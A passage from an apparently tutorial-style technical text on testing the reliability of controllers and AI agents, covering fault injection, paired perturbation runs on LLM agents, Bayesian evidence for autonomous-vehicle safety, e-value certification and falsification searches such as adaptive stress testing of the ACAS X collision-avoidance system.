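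More frequent events can be measured with much less driving. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers a study by an institute funded by American car insurers. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. But Clubic notes that the robotaxis' crash rate in Austin was 4 percent higher than human drivers'. An average over all cities doesn't show this, so testers should also report results for each part of the profile.

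### Counting earlier evidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out any evidence gathered before the road test. Engineers normally have some, for example from simulations or from checks on a simple emergency-braking system. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) developed a form of *conservative Bayesian inference* to take it into account in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*.

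The assessor states only what the earlier evidence supports. In their example, the developers aim for a death rate $\varepsilon$ one hundred times lower than that of human drivers, and the assessor has a confidence $\theta$ that they have achieved it. Many probability distributions fit that statement. The method picks the one that leaves the assessor least confident after the test. If the test is clean, this distribution has just two possibilities: with probability $\theta$ the rate is exactly $\varepsilon$, and otherwise it is barely above the rate $p$ that the assessor wants to rule out. By Bayes' theorem, the confidence after $n$ clean miles is

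$$\frac{\theta e^{-n\varepsilon}}{\theta e^{-n\varepsilon} + (1-\theta)e^{-np}}.$$

Setting this to 0.95 gives

$$n = \frac{\ln\left(19(1-\theta)/\theta\right)}{p - \varepsilon}.$$

Zhao and colleagues report the results for 10 and 90 percent, and the other two rows follow from the formula.

| Confidence before the test that the car meets the goal | Clean miles needed to match human drivers |
|---|---|
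| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row shows how much the result depends on the starting confidence. An assessor who begins at 95 percent needs no road test, so the argument depends entirely on the earlier evidence. That evidence must be good and must not include the miles the assessor is about to count. The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate and independent miles. No amount of driving without failures can support a claim stricter than the developers' goal, because the assessor started with no reason to expect anything better.

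If the monitor fails during the test, the assessor's ability to regain confidence may depend on what the log records. Salako and Muhammad let their safety monitor make one mistake after the assessor had reached 95 percent confidence. If the log records the failure but not whether the monitor braked needlessly or missed a danger, a finite number of further correct decisions restores that confidence. If the log also gives the type of failure, an assessor with the same starting beliefs may never regain it. A good monitor might almost never fail in that way, so the worst-case reading is that this monitor is bad. The less detailed log therefore gave the assessor more confidence than the facts supported. With the detailed log, the assessor can still regain confidence by showing that even a good monitor makes each type of mistake at some minimum rate.

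### What normal operation hides

Feedback can hide a part that is wearing out. Suppose the tank develops a leak that worsens by 0.01 cm a minute every day, and the valve can add at most 1 cm a minute. The controller that adds up past error opens the valve a little further each day and cancels the leak. For a hundred days, the leak lowers the level by less than 0.03 mm. The valve then reaches its limit, and the tank fails about 28 hours later.

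The simpler controller would have failed on day 95, but with plenty of warning. Its steady error is ten times the leak, so the level would already have been 5 cm low on day 50. The better controller makes the leak harder to see, but testers can still find it by logging the valve's position, which shows how much reserve is left. On day 90 only a tenth of the reserve remains, so a twenty-minute downward push of 1 cm a minute, which the tank would have survived on the first day, causes a failure in eleven minutes.

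Backup functions may hardly run during normal operation. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system. Engineers measure its reliability per demand, not per hour. If the plant needs a backup once in 1,000 hours, a test of 10,000 hours produces about ten demands. Even if the backup works every time, the upper bound on its failure rate is still 26 percent, so testers have to trigger such functions on purpose.

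Everyday runs can also hide how close a loop is to instability, even when its controller is an LQG design, optimal for the assumed noise. The loop's *stability margins* are how much stronger or weaker than modelled the actuator can be before the loop becomes unstable. They are properties of the loop, not of a single run. In *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (1978), whose entire abstract is "There are none," the control theorist John Doyle showed that LQG design guarantees no minimum stability margin.

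Doyle's proof is a small example, a plant described by two numbers:

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_2 + u.$$

The dot means rate of change, and noise is left out here. The LQG controller has two settings: $f$, how strongly it acts, and $d$, how strongly it corrects its estimate of the state after each noisy measurement. If the real actuator is $m$ times as strong as the modelled one, the loop can be stable only if

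$$m < 1 + \frac{1}{fd}.$$

The LQG method makes $f$ larger when the designer penalises errors more heavily, and $d$ larger when the designer expects stronger disturbances. When $f$ and $d$ are both 10, the loop becomes unstable if the actuator is more than 1 percent too strong. When both are 100, the limit is 0.01 percent. A test in which the actuator behaves exactly as modelled would not reveal this sensitivity, so testers have to vary the actuator's strength.

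Finally, the profile changes after deployment. Suppose the website agent fails on 1 in 100,000 ordinary days and 1 in 1,000 sale days. If 1 percent of days are sale days, it fails about once in 50,000 days. If the owner starts holding sales on 10 percent of days, it fails about once in 9,200 days, even though the agent is the same. A tester who kept separate results for each kind of day can quickly calculate the new rate, provided that sale days themselves haven't changed.

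The calculation applies only to conditions included in the profile. According to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes motorways, and the cities it covers have practically no snow. Waymo had begun carrying passengers on freeways, but in May 2026 it paused that service in Phoenix and other cities, saying it needed to fix how its cars operated around construction sites.

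## Random shocks, layer by layer

Sensors seldom fail and backups are seldom needed in normal operation, so testers deliberately add shocks to the operational profile, a practice called *fault injection*. Testers have to specify each shock's layer, type (such as a stuck reading), size, start time, duration and frequency, because a result like "the system survived sensor faults" means little without these details.

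### The usual shocks

| Layer | Usual shocks | How testers inject them | Weakness they expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | Step load (a sudden lasting demand), changed parameter such as a weaker pump | Change a term in the simulator, add a weight, send extra visitors to a website | Too little reserve in the actuator, tuning that fits only one model |
| Sensing | Noise, bias, drift, stuck value, missing reading | Overwrite the reading on its way to the controller | Reliance on one sensor, no plausibility check |
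| Communication | Delay, lost or repeated message | Put a relay in the link that holds or drops messages | Oscillation, action on old data |
| Decision | Corrupted memory, outdated instructions, crashed program | Edit the agent's notes, stop the program mid-run | No fallback, errors carried into later steps |
| Actuation | Stuck or weak valve, false report of success | Alter the command after the controller sends it | No check that the action took effect |
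| Supervision | Wrong target, late approval, silenced alarm | Enter a wrong target, hold back the approver's reply | No limits on targets, no safe way to wait |

Two shocks at the same layer can have very different effects. Suppose that half of the tank's level readings get lost, and that the simple controller does nothing when no reading arrives. It then removes 5 percent of the error per minute on average instead of 10. The tank recovers more slowly, but it recovers. A constant delay can be worse. If every reading arrives $d$ minutes late, the level follows

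$$x(k+1) = x(k) - 0.1\,x(k-d),$$

and errors die out only if $0.1 < 2\sin\frac{\pi}{4d+2}$. For a delay of 15 minutes the right-hand side is 0.101, so the loop just holds. For 16 minutes it is 0.095, and the level swings further each time, because the controller is still adding water for a shortage that has already ended.

A wrong target doesn't show up in the controller's error. If an operator types 150 cm instead of 105, the controller fills the tank to 150 cm and then measures an error of zero. The only defence is to limit the targets the system accepts.

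### Shocks for learned controllers

Robust-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks by Gu and colleagues, can inject shocks into a learned controller's sensing, its actuation and the simulated plant. The simulator produces the true state $s_t$, and a module called the observation *disruptor* turns it into a false one, $\tilde{s}_t = D_s(s_t)$, which the controller uses to choose an action $a_t$. The action disruptor changes that action to $\tilde{a}_t = D_a(a_t)$, and the environment disruptor changes how the plant responds.

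The observation disruptor can also corrupt the reward, the score the controller learns from. This matters only during training, because a trained controller with fixed settings chooses its actions from the state alone.

The environment disruptor can act at random or under an opponent's control, and it also has two modes of its own. An internal shift changes the robot, for example by lengthening its torso from 0.3 to 0.5. An external disturbance changes the robot's surroundings, for example by moving a table or adding a second robot arm that gets in the way. Testers can also combine disruptors and let them act at every step, at fixed intervals or at random moments.

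Gu and colleagues added bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the readings or actions of a simulated running robot. Two widely used learning methods got worse quickly as the noise grew, especially when the controller had trained without it. A test report therefore has to state whether the controller was trained with the shocks used to test it.

One method designed to respect safety limits scored better when trained with noise than without it, but a similar method deteriorated quickly. Another method, built to cope with changing dynamics, still did much worse when gravity and wind varied.

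Gu and colleagues also compared false readings chosen by a language model with uniform random noise, both limited to values between 0.2 and 0.8. The language model's readings did more damage. But uniform noise in that range averages 0.5, so even the random noise had a large bias, and the experiment shows little about noise that averages zero.

### Size, onset and duration

Testers can use shock sizes from field data to estimate the failure rate in use, or they can find the breaking point by increasing the shock until the system fails. For the tank, a constant extra inflow of $d$ cm a minute pushes the simple controller's error towards $10d$, so the error exceeds the 9.5 cm limit when $d$ is just above 0.95 cm a minute. With the controller that also adds up past error, the error peaks at about $7.55d$ and stays within the limit until $d$ reaches about 1.26 cm a minute.

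Those breaking points assume an inflow that never stops. The simple controller survives an inflow of 1.5 cm a minute for nine minutes and fails in the tenth. At 3 cm a minute, it fails in the fourth. Varying only the size of the shock, with its duration fixed, finds just one point on the curve relating breaking size to duration. The start time needs to vary too, because a sensor that always sticks while the tank is at rest on target does no visible harm.

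In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) tested programs that predict air quality, a wind turbine's power, an electricity transformer's readings and motorway traffic, each from the previous 96 hours of sensor data. Using a fixed scale of severity, they corrupted this data with eight faults: drift, a weakened signal, noise, spikes, stretched time, compressed time, stuck sensors and missing data.

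Severity runs from 0 to 1. At the top of the scale, drift reaches 0.75 standard deviations of the sensor's usual readings, a spike is ten times that, and missing data leaves a gap half as long as the history. For most of the faults, higher severity also means more affected sensors, up to half of those eligible. The degradation under a fault is

$$D = \frac{\text{mean squared error with the fault}}{\text{mean squared error without it}},$$

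averaged over severities drawn evenly from the scale. The headline figure is the worst $D$ among the eight faults.

On the turbine data, two programs slightly beat a third, called GRU, when the sensors worked, but GRU had the lowest error and the least degradation under the worst fault. A low ratio can also mislead, because a forecaster that is already inaccurate has less accuracy to lose. On the traffic data, a forecaster that just repeats the previous day had a worst $D$ of 1.21, but its error with working sensors was 1.27, almost three times the best program's 0.453. Windmann and colleagues therefore report the errors with and without faults next to the ratio.

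The most harmful fault depended on the task. When the programs had to forecast all seven of the transformer's readings four days ahead, stuck or missing readings usually did the most damage. When they had to forecast only the oil temperature, wrong values did the most damage for all seven programs. A tester therefore can't simply reuse a list of the worst faults from another system, even if it has the same sensors.

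The test also has no feedback. It uses recorded data, which a bad forecast can't change, but a controller that acts on a bad reading affects what the sensor measures next. Windmann and colleagues chose the ends of the severity scale to make datasets comparable, not to match how often faults occur, so they warn against using the scores to certify safety.

The number of shocks active at once depends on how often they come and how long they last. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, corrupted the data of an agent that prevents overloads on a simulated power grid. At each five-minute step, with probability $p$, their program picks one measurement and corrupts it. One time in five it sets the value to zero, and otherwise it multiplies it by a random factor. A corruption lasts six steps on average, so about $6p$ are active at any moment.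 This means one or two corrupted measurements at $p = 20\%$ and about six at $p = 100\%$, so a test at 100 percent is much milder than one in which every measurement is wrong.

### Paired runs

How much a tester gains by running each seed twice, with and without the shock, depends on how closely the two scores move together. If scores have variance $\sigma^2$ and the two runs have correlation $\rho$, the difference between them has variance

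$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

If the results of paired runs have a correlation of 0.9, a tester needs a tenth as many pairs as with unrelated runs. The tank is linear, so two runs with the same everyday disturbances, one with the shock and one without, differ by exactly the effect of the shock.

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) used pairs to test AI agents. They corrupted one of four sources of information: the user's request, the written procedure, the context from earlier conversation, or the description of the tools. Each corruption removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or made something incorrect, giving twelve kinds of shock. A language model wrote each change, and another checked that the task still had the same goal and could be solved correctly. If a change removed information, the agent could ask the user for it.

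Ten models attempted 25 office tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which tests the use of software tools. Each model did every task once unchanged and once with each kind of shock, so it faced 300 shocks per benchmark. With shocks, the average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest unshocked score on APEX-Agents, 88.0, and fell to 47.0. Its larger sibling, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, went only from 84.0 to 80.3.

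One task asked how much value an acquisition would add. The correct calculation subtracts the price multiple paid for the target, 4.5, from the buyer's own multiple, 17.1, and multiplies the result by the target's earnings of $466 million, which gives $5,871.6 million. The shock removed 17.1 from the earlier conversation, but the figure still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could open. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings, multiplied 466 by 4.5 and reported $2,097 million.

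Xu and colleagues conclude that where information is corrupted matters more than how, but their evidence is thin. They measured how closely pairs of shocks matched in which tasks they hurt. The average correlation was 0.45 for two shocks to the same source, 0.37 for two of the same type at different sources, and 0.39 for two with nothing in common. Shocks to the same source were therefore slightly more alike than unrelated shocks, while shocks of the same type were not. The gap of 0.08 between the same-source and same-type averages has a 95 percent interval from 0.00 to 0.15.

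The comparison also covers only which tasks suffer, not how much. The greatest harm came from changes to procedures on one benchmark, APEX-Agents, and from missing information in the user's request on the other, Toolathlon. At most, the result suggests that a tester with little time should cover every source before trying every type of corruption at one of them.

In one source, a false tool description lowered one model's success rate by 21 percentage points, while removing a tool or adding a fake one lowered it by about five. An agent that calls a missing tool gets an error message, but a false description triggers no warning. The groups had only 19 to 23 cases each and contained different tasks, so the effect sizes are rough.

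Xu and colleagues also read the 30 DeepSeek-V4-Flash runs that failed where the unshocked run had succeeded. In 27 of them the agent never said that anything might be wrong, and in none did it suspect its input. But ten of these failures came from APEX-Agents, and ten failures in 300 runs can lower the average by at most 3.3 points. Most of the 41-point drop there must have come from runs outside these 30, probably ones that lost partial credit.

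Pairs are less exact for language models, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next with identical inputs. A model that succeeds 70 percent of the time would succeed without the shock and fail with it in 21 percent of pairs even if the shock did nothing. The reverse would happen just as often, so testers can count the reversals to estimate how many of the failures are due to chance. On Toolathlon, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a net loss of about 20 successes, and the audit found 20 failures there. Hardly any pairs can have gone the other way, which suggests that the shocks caused most of the failures.

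### Combined shocks and common causes

In the tank, a steady push and a stuck sensor were each harmless alone but caused a failure together. To measure such an *interaction*, a tester runs each scenario four times: with neither shock, with only the first, with only the second, and with both. The interaction is the damage from both shocks together minus the sum of the damage from each alone. Xu and colleagues and Windmann and colleagues injected only one shock at a time, so their results don't measure interactions.

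Twelve kinds of shock form 66 pairs and 220 groups of three. Testing each pair on 25 tasks takes 1,650 runs per model on one benchmark, before the tester varies order, size or timing. One design that needs fewer runs switches each shock on or off by a coin toss in every run, so each pair occurs together in about a quarter of the runs. However, this makes failures harder to trace to a cause. Most runs are also far harsher than real life, because six shocks are active on average.

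*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) used shocks in two of its tests of simulated household robots. In the drift test, sensors got worse, responses slowed or the robot's abilities changed partway through a task. In the fault test, the robot missed a grasp, found its path blocked or had an action time out. Each test had 25 runs for each of four planning programs, and about 30 percent of the runs included a second shock.

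| Planner | Drifts detected | Drifts adapted to | Tasks completed under drift | Tasks completed after faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores actions by feasibility | 84% | 84% | 100% | 48% |
| Aims only at finishing the task | 56% | 56% | 100% | 48% |
| Writes code to control the robot | 88% | 56% | 100% | 48% |
| Has added safety checks | 88% | 88% | 88% | 44% |

The planner whose only goal was to finish tasks missed almost half of the drifts and still completed every task. Either the drifts were too mild to matter or the task score doesn't measure the harm they did. The planner with added checks completed fewer tasks, partly because it backed off when rules conflicted. Qin and colleagues had put unavoidable dilemmas, such as conflicting rules, into about a fifth of the runs.

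The fault test can't rank the planners. All four received perfect scores for keeping recovery local and for asking for help only when appropriate, although more than half of their tasks failed. Success rates of 48 and 44 percent differ by only one run. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios do not stress recovery enough. A planner that blindly retries rarely breaks a rule, so it still scores perfectly. The averages also combine runs with one shock and runs with two, so they don't show whether the second shock did extra harm. Two of the planners are simplified versions of published systems, so their results are weak evidence about the originals.

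Shocks that share a cause need a separate test. Suppose a website has two monitoring tools, each down 1 percent of the time. If the outages are independent, both tools are down together in one hour out of 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each tool's downtime comes from network failures that disable both. Each tool is still down 1 percent of the time, but both are down together in about 11 hours out of 10,000. Tests that simulate the outages independently will produce joint outages about one-eleventh as often as they actually occur.

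Injecting a cause is better than injecting its effects separately. A tester who cuts power to a pumping station in the laboratory may find that the pump slows, the level sensor restarts at zero and the messages queue up, in the same order as in a real power cut. In a simulator, the tester has to sample the power cut first and then sample its effects jointly. Injecting causes works only for those that someone has thought of, so records of past outages are a good place to begin.

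### Damage and recovery

A margin gives the worst moment of a run and nothing about what came afterwards. Four further measures describe the course of a shock, each in comparison with a run without it:

- *Depth of degradation* is the largest loss of performance.
- *Time to recover* runs from the end of the shock until performance is back within its normal range for good.
- *Area lost* is the loss added up over time, so a small loss that lasts can count as much as a large brief one.
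- *Permanent damage* is whatever loss remains at the end.

Suppose an extra 1 cm a minute flows into the tank for twenty minutes and then stops. The normal range is an error of at most 1 cm.

| Measure | Reacts to current error only | Also adds up past error |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 8.8 cm | 7.5 cm |
| Time to recover | 21 minutes | 73 minutes |
| Area lost | 200 cm-minutes | 289 cm-minutes |
| Permanent damage | none | none |

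The controller that adds up past error has a better margin than the simple controller but takes more than three times as long to recover. When the inflow stops, its running total is still large, so it keeps removing water until the level is 2.7 cm too low. It is more *robust* than the simple controller because it loses less at the worst moment, but less *resilient* because it recovers more slowly.

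Permanent damage is easy to miss. An AI agent that reads a false number during a sensor fault may save it in its notes and use it for weeks after the sensor recovers. Testers have to keep watching well after the shock ends, and they shouldn't reset the agent's memory between the shock and the check.

Tjhay and colleagues apply the same distinction to their power-grid agent. For robustness, they measure lost reward, changed decisions and the time until the grid fails. For resilience, they measure the area between the reward curves with and without corruption, the time from the first corruption to the lowest reward, and the time from there to the highest reward that follows. By this last measure, an agent can have a "restoration time" even if it never gets back to normal, because some later reward is always the highest unless the run ends at its lowest point. A fixed threshold, like the 1 cm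 for the tank, avoids this problem.

In runs of up to 28 simulated days, the grid lasted about 95 percent as long with $p = 20\%$ as with clean data, and in most settings the agent kept over 90 percent of its reward. But its reward per action fell considerably because it needed more interventions to achieve the same result. Xu and colleagues found something similar when they measured how much computation one model used. After a shock, its successful runs used 73 percent more text on average because of a few very long runs, while the typical run hardly changed. Testers who record only performance will miss these increases.

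The resilience results are harder to interpret. As $p$ rose from 20 to 100 percent in increments of 20 points, the area lost in reward was 47, 146, 55, 111 and 78 per 1,000 steps. More corruption should not do less damage, so with 35 runs per setting this measure is probably too noisy to compare agents. The area based on the state of the grid rose steadily, from 7.6 to 13.5.

### What a failure rate leaves out

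A failure rate from random shocks is correct only for the distribution that produced it, and it doesn't cover combinations that the tester never drew. As with ordinary days and sale days, separate results for each kind of shock let a tester work out the rate for a different mix. If shock $i$ occurs on a fraction $r_i$ of trips, and no trip has more than one shock, then the failures due to shocks make up

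$$\sum_i r_i \times \Pr(\text{failure} \mid \text{shock } i)$$

of all trips. A buyer in a dusty climate can enter a higher rate for blocked sensors without repeating the tests. The same goes for severity. If a system fails only in the top tenth of a severity scale, an even draw makes it fail in 10 percent of shocked runs. In the field, where such severe faults may be one in a thousand, it would fail in 0.1 percent.

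Many shocks never reach the output. A corrupted reading may arrive when the controller has no decision to make, a filter may remove it, or the next correct reading may undo it. In Tjhay and colleagues' test with $p = 20\%$, about 200 new corruptions per 1,000 steps changed only six decisions, so at most about one corruption in 33 changed a decision.

This matters most when no test shock causes a failure. After 10,000 harmless shocks, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03 percent per shock. If only 300 of them changed a decision, the bound is 1 percent per shock that changes a decision. The 0.03 percent bound holds as long as shocks in real use are absorbed as often as they were in testing. Testers should log whether the controller used the corrupted value, whether its decision changed and whether the plant responded. Tools such as DriveFI, which selects faults for self-driving cars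 that are likely to matter, are designed to avoid test runs in which the shock is absorbed (see *Searching for rare failures and estimating how likely they are*).

### Certifying a safety allowance during operation

A controller can learn from the disturbances it encounters instead of relying on a distribution of shocks chosen in advance. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) presents a way to do this with a statistical guarantee. The paper's "robustness margin" is a safety allowance built into the controller, which is different from the margin of a run.

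A function $h(x)$ measures how safe the state is, for example a robot's clearance from obstacles after allowing for its braking distance. It is negative when the state is unsafe. Before each move, the controller predicts the next value $\hat{h}$ and accepts the move only if

$$\hat{h} - c \geq (1-\gamma)\,h(x),$$

where $c$ is the allowance and $\gamma$ sets how fast the robot may approach the limit. Afterwards, the controller records the shortfall $Y$, the amount by which the true value fell below the prediction. As long as $Y$ never exceeds $c$, a robot that starts safe stays safe. A large $c$ makes it slow and timid, so the aim is to find the smallest allowance that shortfalls rarely exceed.

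The method tests the pessimistic hypothesis that the chance of exceeding $c$ is always at least $\alpha$. It keeps a running score of the evidence against this, called an *e-value*, which starts at 1. After each step it multiplies the score by

$$1 + \lambda(\alpha - Z),$$

where $Z$ is 1 if the shortfall exceeded $c$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets how much each step counts. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, a good step multiplies the score by 1.05 and a bad one by 0.55. If the pessimistic hypothesis is true, the score can't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. So once the score passes 20, the controller can reject the hypothesis with an error rate of 5 percent. That takes 62 good steps in a row, or 74 good steps if there is one bad step among them.

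The largest permitted $\lambda$, $1/(1-\alpha)$, gives the clean-record formula from tests under normal operation. Each good step then multiplies the score by $1/(1-\alpha)$, and a single bad step reduces it to zero permanently. The controller needs only 29 good steps, but it can't make any mistakes. A smaller $\lambda$ requires more steps but allows some mistakes.

"Anytime-valid" means the controller may check the score after every step and stop as soon as it is high enough, which would invalidate an ordinary test. The steps don't have to be independent or come from a fixed distribution. The method can also start new tests as it goes, but they must share the 5 percent, so a tester can't repeat a failed test until it passes.

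A certificate shows only that the risk was below $\alpha$ at some past moment. To use it now, Trakas and colleagues must assume that the designer already knows a fallback allowance that no shortfall can exceed and that always leaves the robot a permitted move. They must also assume that the designer knows a limit on how fast the risk can rise as the robot moves and the disturbances change. A sudden new kind of shock can violate both assumptions. The method can therefore make a cautious controller less cautious, but it can't show that the fallback was cautious enough.

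In simulated drives through a maze, Trakas and colleagues set the permitted risk at 30 percent per step, and no run of their method exceeded it. Of two existing methods that control the risk only on average over time, one exceeded the limit at some point in 99.5 percent of runs and the other in 65.5 percent. But 30 percent is a loose limit. If the certificates have a 20 percent error rate, the paper's bound on the chance of ever leaving the safe region reaches 100 percent within five steps of the earliest possible certificate. That bound is very pessimistic, because breaking the condition on $h$ once doesn't necessarily take the robot out of the safe region.

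The gain in speed depended on how much the designers knew. With the crudest limit on how fast the risk could rise, the robot kept 97 percent of the fallback allowance on average and took 54.4 seconds, the same time as with the fallback. With limits based on the shape of the obstacles and the direction of the disturbances, it kept 52 percent and took 51.3 seconds.

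## Searching for rare failures and estimating how likely they are

Random shocks can take very long to expose a weakness. In the water tank, coin-toss shocks of 1 cm almost never break the 9.5 cm limit within half an hour, while a steady push of the same size always breaks it by minute 29. Testers can find the steady push by having a program choose the disturbances and adjust them after each run to bring the system closer to failure. This is useful even when the system has no enemies. Wind has no intentions, but a program that chooses the gusts can still find the ones that an aircraft handles worst. (Real opponents, who have aims and limited access, come under *Coordinated attacks*.)

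Corso and colleagues separate three tasks. *Falsification* looks for any disturbance that makes the system fail. *Most-likely failure analysis* looks for the failure with the highest probability under a model of the disturbances. *Failure probability estimation* measures how often the system fails under that model.

The answers can be very different. Suppose the tank's shocks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm, so large shocks are possible but rare. A falsification program could return a single push of 10 cm, which breaks the limit but would practically never happen. The most likely failure is the lowest-energy attack described earlier, because sequences with more energy are less likely under a bell curve. That attack is about 370 times as likely as 29 pushes of exactly 1 cm. The chance that the level is outside the limit in any given minute is about 35 in a million. An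 engineer can start repairing the controller from any failing run, but deciding whether to use the controller requires knowing the probability of failure.

### The search loop

A search program generates a sequence of disturbances, written as a list of numbers. A simulator runs the system with that sequence, and a monitor computes the margin. The program uses the margin to choose another sequence, and the loop repeats until the margin turns negative or the program reaches its simulation limit.

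*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The search program chooses seven throttle settings and three brake settings, each spread evenly over 50 seconds. Full throttle for the first three settings and none afterwards brings the car to 119.6 within the 20 seconds, a margin of 0.4. Full throttle throughout brings it to 120.2, so the run fails with a margin of −0.2.

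A simple search can make the tank fail in 30 simulations, compared with an average of about 268 million random runs. It scores each run by how far the level is above its target at minute 29. It starts from a coin-toss sequence, reverses one push at a time, and keeps the change if the final level is higher. Reversing a push of −1 always raises the final level, so after the starting run and 29 trials every push is +1 and the tank fails. This works because the tank is linear, whereas in most systems the effect of one disturbance depends on the others.

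### Turning a requirement into a margin

A requirement such as "the level stays below the limit and returns within 10 seconds" combines a height with a time, so its margin isn't obvious. *Signal temporal logic*, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, provides rules for computing one:

- A comparison such as "the error is at most 9.5" has the margin 9.5 minus the error.
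- "Always" takes the smallest margin over the period.
- "At some point" takes the largest margin over the period.
- "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Not" reverses the sign.

Take a small laboratory tank whose controller removes a tenth of the error every second. Let $e(t)$ be the height of the water above its target, in centimetres. The height must never exceed 9.5, and at every moment it must be at most 1 at some point in the next 10 seconds. The margin is

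$$m = \min\Big(\min_t\,[9.5 - e(t)],\;\; \min_t \max_{t \le s \le t+10}[1 - e(s)]\Big).$$

The inner maximum selects the best moment in each 10-second window, and the outer minimum selects the worst window. If someone empties a bucket into the tank and the level jumps by 6 cm, it is still 2.1 cm too high after 10 seconds. The margin is 3.5 for the height part of the requirement and −1.1 for the return part, so the run fails by 1.1 even though the water never came near the limit. After a jump of 2.5 cm, the level is only 0.87 cm too high after 10 seconds, and the run passes by 0.13.

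The formula gives only the lowest margin among the parts, so while the return part has the lower margin, raising the peak does not improve the search's score. Corso and colleagues warn that quantities measured in large numbers can dominate the margin. This could happen in a requirement on both a car's speed, in the tens or hundreds, and its engine speed, in the thousands. Testers can rescale the quantities if they know their ranges. They can also score each part separately and have the program learn which one to pursue.

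### Where searches get stuck

Search methods differ in what they need from the simulator and in how they fail.

| Method | How it searches | Where it gets stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box optimisation | Adjusts the whole disturbance sequence, using only the score of each run | Sequences that no small change makes worse; long runs, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially |
| Path planning | Grows a tree of partial runs towards a failure | Simulators that can't return to an earlier state; random behaviour; very long runs |
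| Reinforcement learning | Trains a program to choose each disturbance from the current state | Small simulation budgets; training that breaks down easily |
| Surrogate model | Searches a fast approximation and checks its failures on the original | Failures that exist only in the approximation, or only in the original |

A black-box search might keep moving a gust earlier until no small change in timing makes the outcome worse, and so miss the crash that a gust an hour later would cause. *Simulated annealing* moves past such points by sometimes accepting a proposal that raises the margin. If the rise is $\Delta$, the program accepts the proposal with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta}$. For a rise of 0.5, that is 61 percent when $\beta$ is 1 and under 1 percent when $\beta$ is 10. A program can start with a low $\beta$ to explore widely and raise it later to concentrate on the best region.

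*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) points out another problem with path planning. Many path-planning methods extend a search tree from whichever state is closest to a chosen point, but "closest" has no clear meaning when a state mixes altitudes, speeds and on-off settings.

### Finding the most likely failure

Lee and colleagues developed *adaptive stress testing* because a search can almost always cause some failure. An oncoming driver who swerves at the last moment can hit any self-driving car, and that tells its designers little. Their method uses reinforcement learning to find failures that are also likely. At each step $t$, the program chooses a disturbance $x_t$ when the simulator is in state $s_t$, and receives the reward

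$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step.}\end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ is the distance by which the run missed a failure. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so a program that maximises its total reward also looks for the most likely sequence.

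The bonus for failure must be large enough to make a failure the best-scoring outcome. For the tank with bell-curve shocks, the logarithms add up to minus half the energy of the sequence, apart from a constant, so the most likely failure scores −8.6 before any bonus. Without a bonus, the best-scoring sequence would raise the level by only 5.3 cm, losing 2.6 points for unlikely shocks and 4.2 for falling short of the limit. Its total of −6.9 is higher than −8.6, so the program would learn to avoid failure unless the bonus were above 1.7.

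Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The American aviation regulator had supplied them as finished programs whose internal state the researchers couldn't read, so their search chose the seeds of the simulator's random numbers, which determined how the pilots flew. Replaying the same seeds returned the simulation to any earlier point. The search built a tree of seeds, returning most often to branches that had scored well but still exploring those it had rarely tried.

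They searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 runs for each, and found near mid-air collisions in 18 of them. In 100 three-aircraft encounters, with 1,000 runs for each, they found near mid-air collisions in 25. Plain random simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters when given the same computing time as the search.

In several of the two-aircraft failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to respond. In one of them, the lower aircraft began to climb straight into the other's path. In some of the three-aircraft failures, ACAS X instructed all three to climb at the same rate, so they got no further apart vertically. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

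The program chose the pilots' actions, so the 18 percent is not a failure rate. A later version of ACAS X had a near mid-air collision in roughly 1 in 5,700 of about six million random encounters from the same traffic model.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and rewarded the search for finding failures that occurred in only one of them. In 2,700 encounters, they found 10 in which only ACAS X failed. A search for encounters in which only TCAS failed found 22. These results fit other evidence that ACAS X is safer, but the search also identified situations in which it does worse. In one, both aircraft were climbing or descending fast and ACAS X warned the pilots too late. Testers can use the same method to find failures that a software update has introduced.

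"Most likely" refers to a single path, so a different type of failure may be more common overall if it can happen in many slightly different ways. The ranking also depends on the model of the disturbances. For example, in some of the failures, a pilot flying level suddenly climbed or dived towards the other aircraft. Lee and colleagues expect such manoeuvres to be even rarer in reality than in their model, which left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots aware of each other.

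### Estimating the probability of failure

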